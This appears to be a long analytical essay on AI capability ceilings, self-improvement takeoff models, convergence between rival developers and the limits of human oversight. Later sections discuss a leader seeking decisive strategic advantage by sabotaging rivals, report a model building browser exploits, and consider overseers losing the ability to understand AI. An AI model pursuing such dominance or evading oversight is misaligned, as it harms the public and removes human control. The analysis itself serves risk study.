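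On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put these results in historical context by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. One might suspect that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something is always true. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a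 quarter of human results over the past decade.

These problems had resisted experts for decades, so human performance in mathematics was well below what was possible. Some of the improvement seems to have come from combining existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used one of his favourite techniques. A person who knows a few fields deeply will miss many such connections.

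One could still describe Alpöge's proof as the work of a person using AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the human contribution keeps shrinking, mathematics will resemble chess in this respect.

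The results haven't yet brought anyone much power. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the OpenAI results in October. One result was a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but for a signal with a billion points the improvement in the formula is less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson expects some of the new ideas to become useful once people understand them.

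Ord argues that much of AI's recent improvement came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that AI may level off in fields where no such check exists. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof within minutes or hours. A forecast may take months to check, and even then luck obscures the result. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60 per cent will still score better than one who says 70 in the three cases out of ten when the event doesn't happen. Each test of persuasion requires a new group of people.

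This makes the near-tie in forecasting harder to interpret. Bots might level off because nobody can forecast better, or because training them to forecast better is slow. In the second case, developers could raise the ceiling by finding a better source of feedback.

### What would count against each view

The Astral Codex Ten post proposes forecasting as a test of the dispute. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then levels off, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI far surpasses them, we should expect it to do the same elsewhere. The post predicts that we will have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer by mid-2028.

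That timetable seems optimistic, because a small lead would fit either view. A 20-point lead would be much clearer, because it would match the professionals' lead over bots in 2025. If bots achieved it by the end of 2028, over several hundred geopolitical questions with no market price to copy, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would have failed. If bots were still only level with professionals by then, while the same models kept improving at other work, the high-ceiling view of forecasting would look doubtful, even more so if combining the bots' and professionals' forecasts brought no improvement.

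For persuasion, researchers could repeat the debating experiment with each new generation of models. If the effect stayed near 13 points through 2028, that would suggest a limit not far above the best debaters. Evidence against the low-ceiling view would have to show AI persuading people to make larger sacrifices than a donation, and it might come from crime rather than experiments. Police could compare victims' losses in scams run by AI with losses in scams run by skilled people.

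The high-ceiling view would lose some support if much stronger models made little progress on the mathematics problems still open on djbinder's list. But the low-ceiling view depends more on how AI performs at work that no computer can check, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty. If AI clearly outperformed experienced people at such work by 2028, it would be hard to argue that mathematics and chess are exceptions.

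## How the distance to the ceiling changes an AI takeoff

If AI has a lot of headroom, the danger depends partly on how fast it uses that headroom up. Researchers often model a takeoff with an equation for something that helps to improve itself, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = kA^r.

A is AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and k is a constant. The power r sets how much faster progress becomes as AI becomes more capable. If r is 0, greater capability doesn't speed up progress, and growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling capability speeds up progress but less than doubles its speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress, and capability goes to infinity at a finite time.

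Small differences in r matter much more over time. Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After one year, capability is 2.25 if r is 0.5, 2.72 if r is 1, and 2.87 if r is 1.1. After ten years, it is 36 if r is 0.5, about 22,000 if r is 1, and infinite if r is 1.1.

Nobody expects infinite capability, so the equation must eventually fail. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − A/K) adds a ceiling at K. The curve is then S-shaped for any r above zero, not just for exponential growth. Capability rises fastest at a third of the ceiling if r is 0.5, at half if r is 1, and at two-thirds if r is 2. With a higher r, capability therefore climbs more steeply and levels off more suddenly.

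### A takeoff with a ceiling built in

Davidson and Houlden quantify these curves in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research, which the paper defines as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software, including algorithms and training data.

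Three inputs matter most. The first is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based partly on asking AI researchers. The second is the returns to research (r), which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the ceiling, which ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

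The returns r and the power in the growth equation are different numbers, but the threshold for both is 1. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. The estimate of 1.2 started from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Allowing for gains in capability and for improvements made after a model's main training raised this to about 4. Reductions for fixed computing power, the lack of new and larger machines to explore, and the approaching ceiling then brought it down to 1.2.

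The calculation takes one doubling of software at a time and applies two rules:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / number of doublings to the ceiling).

Here p measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. The paper's median is 0.3, so doubling the researchers makes progress about 23 per cent faster. The second rule lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, until r is zero at the ceiling. Halfway through the doublings to the ceiling, the same proportional increase in research effort gives half as many doublings of software as at the start. At the ceiling, 1/r is infinite, so the next doubling would never finish.

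Suppose the initial speed-up is 8 and r starts at 1.2. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling now takes about 11 days. A ceiling 6 OOMs away allows about 20 doublings, and one 16 OOMs away allows about 53. The two rules then give these times:

| Improvement in software | Months with the ceiling at 6 OOMs | Months with the ceiling at 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
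| 5 doublings (32-fold) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 15 doublings (about 33,000-fold) | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 88 | 6.8 |

One ceiling is ten billion times higher than the other, but the first thousandfold improvement takes only ten days longer under the lower one. After a year, software is about 130,000 times better under the lower ceiling and 270 million times better under the higher one. With no ceiling, r would stay at 1.2 and software would become infinitely good after 11 months.

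The conversion from orders of magnitude to doublings is rough. Forethought estimates the ceiling using training efficiency, but counts a doubling of software as any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. Software doubles about twice as often by the second measure, so adjusting for this would put both ceilings further away and make the early months even more alike.

The initial speed-up has a much larger effect on the beginning of the takeoff. Under the lower ceiling, the first ten doublings would take about 15 months with a speed-up of 2 and less than one month with a speed-up of 32.

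However, the table starts r at 1.2 in both columns, which probably understates how much the ceiling affects the early months. Forethought got that figure by lowering an estimate of 1.7, assuming that the limit was about 10 OOMs away and that software would move closer to it before AI automated the research. The same adjustment gives a starting r of about 0.85 if the limit is 6 OOMs away and 1.38 if it is 16. The first ten doublings then take 5.6 and 3.0 months respectively, so a low ceiling would make the start noticeably slower, though still fast.

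### What the model predicts

Forethought ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The results give about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. The chances of the same progress happening within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent respectively. A "year of progress" means the average yearly progress from 2020 to 2024, from software and computing power together. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

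The practical effect of a millionfold increase in effective compute is hard to predict. The paper cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that it might produce a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. By that guess, a company that began with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts would then have 30 million, each ahead of the top experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

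The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends heavily on the ceiling. Progress that fast requires limits more than about 10 OOMs away and returns that stay high until software is close to those limits. In another version of the model, AI takes over research gradually, so the starting point is earlier, r is higher and the ceilings are 3 OOMs further away. In that version, the chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56 to 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years rises from 17 to 32 per cent.

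Davidson and Houlden warn that the distance to the limit is their least certain input. They begin with the human brain, which does perhaps 10^24 steps of computation in 30 years of learning. If training the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 steps, software could improve by 4 orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's efficiency. They widen this estimate to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude.

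The paper then adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain. The largest item is longer training, because a brain has far more connections than experiences to learn from. Training it for longer might give the same ability with between a tenth and a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30, and better coordination between AIs 3 to 10. Multiplying all the highest guesses gives 14 OOMs, which the paper cuts to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

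Several of these ranges are little more than guesses. The paper gives no strong reason to rule out a gain of 3,000x, rather than 30x, from better learning algorithms. But the largest historical gain in training efficiency it cites is about 100x, over three years. The estimate of three years of progress in one year is therefore more reliable than any estimate of where the takeoff would end.

### Better chips and more of them

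Software is only one of the things AI could improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the room for better chips and for making more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds how long each kind of improvement takes, and how likely each is to keep accelerating once AI and robots do all the work:

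| What AI improves | Room before physical limits | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 or 13 OOMs | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | 6 OOMs | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% |
| Chip production | 5 OOMs on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's energy | Years to build factories | 80% |

The estimate for chip technology comes from the Landauer limit on erasing bits. Davidson and colleagues assume that a simple arithmetic step erases about ten bits. A joule of energy could then support about 3 × 10^19 steps, compared with about 10^13 today. Current chip designs would allow only about 2 of these 6 orders of magnitude of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow more than 6.

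Energy limits chip production. AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues think this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow 300,000 times as much computing, even if chips never became more efficient.

A low ceiling on software might only interrupt a takeoff. Forethought describes a scenario in which software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude and then slows down, before better chips and automated factories start a slower acceleration. The chance of acceleration rises to about 90 per cent if AI automates all three kinds of work, because robots that build robots can multiply with little need for new ideas. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Building factories involves more of these obstacles than editing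 software, so the later stages would give governments more chances to intervene.

### How short a cycle can get

In the Forethought model, software doubles every 11 days from the start, although training a new model now takes about three months. Ord thinks such delays determine the shape of a takeoff. An AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can start work, so capability rises in steps.

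Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Any number of doublings can fit into four years, but only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and capability stays finite however much each cycle adds.

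If research cycles can't get shorter than some minimum time, a takeoff could go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at about today's rate. As AI takes over the research, the cycles get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the cycles are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, capability approaches the ceiling and levels off.

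Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first four doublings take 22.5 months. After that, capability doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase per year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, this fast phase can last only about 16 months. If the ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level, it can last about four years. The first two years are the same in both cases.

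Forethought tried to account for training time in another version of the model, where developers use some of their improvements to speed up training. Training time halves whenever research speed doubles. The results hardly change, but only because the model sets no minimum training time. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

A minimum cycle length limits the number of cycles but not how much AI improves in each one. If training always took three months, but each new model were ten times better than the last, AI would still improve 10,000-fold in a year. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report how long their cycles take. Those figures would show a takeoff speeding up and are easier to measure than the distance to the ceiling.

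### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's. He doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough to reach that level. He calls the idea an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four more reasons to doubt it.

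One reason progress may slow is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry's research effort grew about 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves get harder, which would slow AI researchers too.

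In the Forethought model, r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The history of chips also supports the case for acceleration. The 18-fold increase in research effort was about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort gave about five doublings of output. Forethought reports a similar ratio for computing power per dollar. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as the output supplies the next round of research. Chips did not meet this condition in that period, because people did the research.

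Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process could never become more than ten times faster. Forethought allows for a weaker form of bottleneck. In its simplest calculation, 900 times as much research labour makes software improve only 15 times faster, because computing power for experiments stays fixed. In this model, more labour can always make up for some of the missing computing power, an assumption that may be too optimistic. But even a tenfold limit would allow a fast takeoff, since progress in the example with the ceiling at 16 OOMs peaks at 9.6 times its recent speed.

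Another objection is that resources and physical laws eventually stop any rapid growth. Forethought and Ord accept this, and disagree with Thorstad mainly about how soon it would happen. Thorstad points out that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in chips, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeoff that starts with software running on existing machines.

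The hardest objection to answer is the last one, Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

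Linear growth in chess ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning, so evidence from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. Forethought avoids this problem by measuring how useful software is for AI research. But a model of research output can't show what the resulting AI could do outside AI research. Ord similarly objects that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, which is not quite an explosion of intelligence.

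Thorstad's criticism of the older arguments for an explosion is persuasive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued for an especially fast takeoff by assuming that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, but that effort rose 18-fold. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

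However, a takeoff could be very fast without the sustained acceleration that Thorstad rejects. With Forethought's median values, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, which is about three doublings under the lower ceiling and nine under the higher one. Each later doubling takes longer than the last, but software still improves more than a hundred-thousandfold within a year in both cases. Even if Thorstad is right that growth soon slows, institutions could have only months to respond.

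### How much AI speeds up its own research

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on the initial speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's outside evaluation of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

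Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's estimate was a little lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The two estimates are compatible. If progress has doubled and AI caused at least half of the increase, progress without AI would have been at most 1.5 times the old rate. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of between 1.33 and 2.

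Other results suggest that AI is still far from doing all of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best agents achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The test covers only one method, but full automation would have to include inventing methods.

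AI can speed up research without inventing much, by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. The speedup is limited because people still have to choose what to try, but that limit may be rising. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult decisions in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But agreeing with a researcher about the next step is easier than planning a whole project, so these figures are consistent with the poor results on invention.

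None of this evidence reveals much about the height of the ceiling. In the example with Forethought's median values, the tenth doubling of software takes 13 days under the lower ceiling and 9.5 under the higher one, and earlier doublings differ less. The clearest warning of a nearby ceiling would be doublings that took longer and longer even though AI was doing more of the research. METR's finding of no strongly diminishing returns makes a ceiling just above today's AI less likely, but it is consistent with a ceiling either 6 or 16 OOMs away.

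## Whether rival AI developers converge near a shared ceiling

If several developers approach the same ceiling, the leader nears it first and slows down while the others are still improving quickly. The others then catch up, so on this argument a lead in AI is temporary.

Suppose two developers follow identical S-shaped curves with a growth rate of 4 per year, one of them half a year behind the other. As a share of the ceiling, the leader's capability is

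A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t)),

where t is the number of years since the leader passed the halfway point. The follower's capability is A(t − 0.5).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Gap | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the widest gap | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 7.1 |
| Half a year before | 27% | 5% | 22% | 5.7 |
| Widest gap | 73% | 27% | 46% | 2.7 |
| Half a year after | 95% | 73% | 22% | 1.3 |
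| A year after | 99% | 95% | 4.1% | 1.04 |

The follower stays half a year behind the leader throughout, but it catches up in capability because half a year of progress adds very little near the ceiling.

These percentages are the same however high the ceiling is. Convergence limits how far rivals can get ahead of one another, but the height of the ceiling determines how far AI can get ahead of people. If the ceiling is twice the ability of a human expert, then when the gap is widest, the leader's AI is about 1.5 times as able as the expert and the follower's is about half as able as the expert. If the ceiling is a million times human ability, both developers' AIs are far beyond anyone who might want to restrain them.

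Faster growth widens the gap between developers. If both grew twice as fast and the follower were still half a year behind, the gap would peak at 76 per cent of the ceiling. Ord warns that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because a few months' delay would mean a much larger difference in capability.

### What a leader could do before the gap closes

In the original example, the gap stays above half its peak for almost a year. The leader could use that year to seek a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, quotes a passage in which Bostrom sets the standard at "complete world domination".

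The convergence argument assumes that the follower keeps growing. A leader might prevent this by sabotaging the follower's data centres, buying up the supply of chips or persuading a government to shut the follower down. A temporary lead in capability could then become permanent.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the other by building AI as capable as people. The country that built it would still have to turn that capability into wealth, power and influence, which might prove unworkable in some areas. A one-year lead would leave enough time for a cyberattack but little for building chip factories or rearming. The leader might also wait too long to use its advantage, because it can't see the ceiling and might expect its lead to keep growing.

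### Meek models

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) quantifies the convergence argument by comparing two developers that start with the same budget. The "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000 on training a model, while the leader increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

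They measure capability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. (Precisely, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next.) With effective compute C,

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is irreducible error. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the rest, so each increase reduces the error by less than the one before.

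With these inputs, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. At that point the leader's model typically gives the correct next word 22 per cent more probability than the meek model does. After ten years the leader spends about $340 million on each model while the meek developer still spends $1,000, but the leader's advantage has fallen to 9 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues expect even faster convergence for people who only want to run models, because they estimate that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Cheap commercial models had come very close to the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

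The result depends on every model learning to predict the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) or from AI-generated data. They also make an exception for contests, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins. Both are major limits, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, and rivalry between developers or armies is a contest.

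*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, proves that whether the gap between two developers closes depends on the measure used. If the measure has an upper limit and both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the gap eventually closes. With no upper limit, it closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

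Suppose the leader's AI makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of the steps of a task, and the follower's in 1 per cent. Later the rates fall to 0.001 and 0.1 per cent. The gap in reliability per step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1 percentage points. But the longest task each AI can finish half the time, measured in steps, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. That length rises from about 690 steps to 69,000 for the leader's AI, and from 69 to 690 for the follower's. A customer with short tasks would see the two AIs converge, while one with a year-long project would see the leader pull away.

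### When the economy diverges

Two countries with equally good models would still differ in power if one had far more chips to run them on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both had the same model and used only these chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies.

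Sytsma asks when such differences would grow instead of fading. A decisive economic advantage, in Sytsma's sense, is a lead that feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model has a leading and a following bloc and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they deploy AI, and in hardware. Once an initial head start has faded, the technology gap changes according to

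growth of technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap.

If λ is negative, the technology lead fades as knowledge spreads, and if it is positive, the lead compounds, as in an intelligence explosion. β is how much a bloc's technology improves as the bloc gains experience using it. Better technology also increases deployment at a rate ρ, higher income pays for more hardware, and a shortage of hardware limits deployment.

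Suppose a lead in technology and a lead in deployment would each fade by 20 per cent a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each lead adds to the other faster than the other fades, and both eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year. When hardware is plentiful, both leads grow whenever β × ρ exceeds the product of the two rates of fading (here 0.09 against 0.04).

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges:

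| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| λ, the technology lead's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 a year |
| Rate at which a deployment lead fades | 0.09 to 0.36 a year |
| Rate at which a hardware lead fades | 0.10 to 0.37 a year |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of an income lead on hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 a year |
| Productivity of AI compared with a human worker | 1 to 16 times |
| Length of the head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

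The blocs converged in about a fifth of the 4,000 simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share with this income gap was 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment, and 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment.

The share is high in large part because Sytsma drew λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in roughly 2,500 of the simulations. Of those, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap. In the remaining 1,500 or so, where a technology lead fades if nothing renews it, only 82 (about 5 per cent) did. In nearly all of those 82, the leader kept reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

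In a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma stresses that economies may diverge even if the best AIs converge. The simulations only modestly support this claim. Even in the 82 cases, deployment keeps renewing the leader's technological advantage, so capability doesn't converge for long. In the scenario closest to a shared ceiling, which Sytsma calls a "scaling wall", every lead fades quickly, the leader learns little from experience, and the two blocs return to parity.

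The model also has no ceiling on technology, and it assumes that AI can replace any worker and stays under control. It tracks income, which is only one source of power. Its results still suggest that a follower's ability to resist a lead depends on what caused it. Sytsma simulated a strong attempt to slow the leader's research and hardware supply, beginning when the leader was already five times richer. This prevented a hundredfold income gap in 93 per cent of cases where the lead came from reinvestment and deployment, but in only 12 per cent of cases with self-reinforcing technology.

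### Whether the ceiling is shared

Ord notes that different takeoffs might end at different levels if data, chips or algorithms set the ceiling. For example, one company may have records of how millions of customers work, while its rival has only public text. A country under export controls may have to use worse chips. If the follower's ceiling is 60 per cent as high as the leader's, the gap settles at 40 per cent of the leader's level.

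The leading developer could also have the lower ceiling. If it had committed to a kind of neural network that could not be improved further, a follower with a better idea would overtake it. Different ceilings therefore make a lasting lead possible, but the current leader would not necessarily be the one to hold it.

Fogelson and colleagues accept that secret algorithms and private data could slow followers considerably. They still expect convergence on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress still reaches the whole field. Progress seems likely to keep spreading while researchers change jobs and publish papers. This would be less certain if AI did the research inside one company, because departing researchers would no longer carry the findings to competitors.

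Followers can also learn from the leader's products. Suppose a leader uses each generation of its AI to build the next, then sells the third. A follower could use that third generation to help build a fourth, without paying to develop the first two. It could also train its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. The leader can prevent much of this by keeping its best models to itself, but it then loses sales, and someone may still steal the models.

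### How far apart developers are now

In late 2026 the leading companies are close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, tying with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 behind newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which shared first place. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is eight points above Gemini 4 Argon, the same as the average gap between closed and open-weight models, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) equates to about four months of progress.

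Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than Kimi's 93 days.

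Raschka's figures show no clear trend in the lag. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon Ergo was 175. But a steady lag is poor evidence against convergence, since in the example with two S-shaped curves the lag stays the same even as the curves converge. The better test is whether a lag of a given length corresponds to a shrinking difference in what the models can do.

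Mozilla's figures allow a rough version of this test. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, a lead of 4.4 months, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They would do so by improving faster, not because the leaders had reached a ceiling, since both lengths are still growing exponentially.

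All these comparisons have weaknesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If leading developers keep more of their best work private, the gap measured from public models could shrink even as their actual lead grows.

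### Less reason to race, more developers to watch

A temporary lead is worth less than a lasting one, which weakens the case for racing. In a separate RAND model, the decision to race depends on weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risk. Suppose a government values a lasting lead at 100 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. If racing raises its chance of leading by 30 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2, it expects to gain 30 and lose 20, so it races. If rivals would soon catch up and the lead were worth only 10, it would expect to gain 3 and lose 20, so it would not race.

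This reasoning works only if governments believe the lead will fade before anyone can exploit it. A government that fears what a rival could do in a single year still has a reason to race. Gundlach and colleagues also describe a safety argument for moving faster. If a trusted organisation invested heavily, it would have powerful models well before they became common, and could use the time to learn how to make them safe. This argument depends on the organisation using that time for safety research rather than to extend its lead.

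Convergence makes a single dominant power less likely, but it also gives dangerous abilities to many more people. Fogelson and colleagues note that once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

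Whether having many developers is dangerous depends on how the effects of their models combine. If each developer had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a model that caused a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 3 per cent with three developers and 63 per cent with a hundred. If well-behaved models could together contain a bad one, having more of them might make everyone safer.

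More developers would also make any agreement to limit AI harder to enforce. Gundlach and colleagues note that American rules single out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and European rules those trained with more than 10^25. At their rate of algorithmic progress, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 6 × 10^23 in five years, far below both thresholds. With cheaper hardware as well, a training run that costs $100 million now would then cost about $108,000. The same problem applies to export controls on chips, which Fogelson and colleagues expect to delay a rival on measures with an upper limit, but not to stop it.

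Gundlach and colleagues see a "governance window" while only a few organisations can build the most capable models. Governments have fewer developers to watch during this period, but those developers also have the most to gain from breaking an agreement, because their lead is worth most before others catch up.

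## What human oversight can do across small and large capability gaps

Whether one developer leads or many converge, someone has to decide if an AI's work is safe to use. A person's approval is informative only if they are more likely to approve good work than bad. Suppose 5 per cent of an AI's proposals are harmful, and a reviewer approves 95 per cent of the good ones. If the reviewer approves 20 per cent of the harmful ones, only about 1 per cent of approved proposals are harmful. If the reviewer approves 95 per cent of the harmful ones too, 5 per cent of approved proposals are harmful, the same as without review, and the review only adds delay. As AI gets further ahead of its reviewers, they find it harder to tell harmful proposals from good ones.

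### Checking, understanding and stopping

An overseer may be able to check an AI's answer, understand the reasons for it, or stop the system. Overseers can have some of these abilities without the others, and as the capability gap grows, the first one they lose is usually the ability to understand the AI's reasons.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that people find its 17 million lines of Lean almost unreadable. Alpöge has not released the ordinary-language version, which is about 60,000 pages long.

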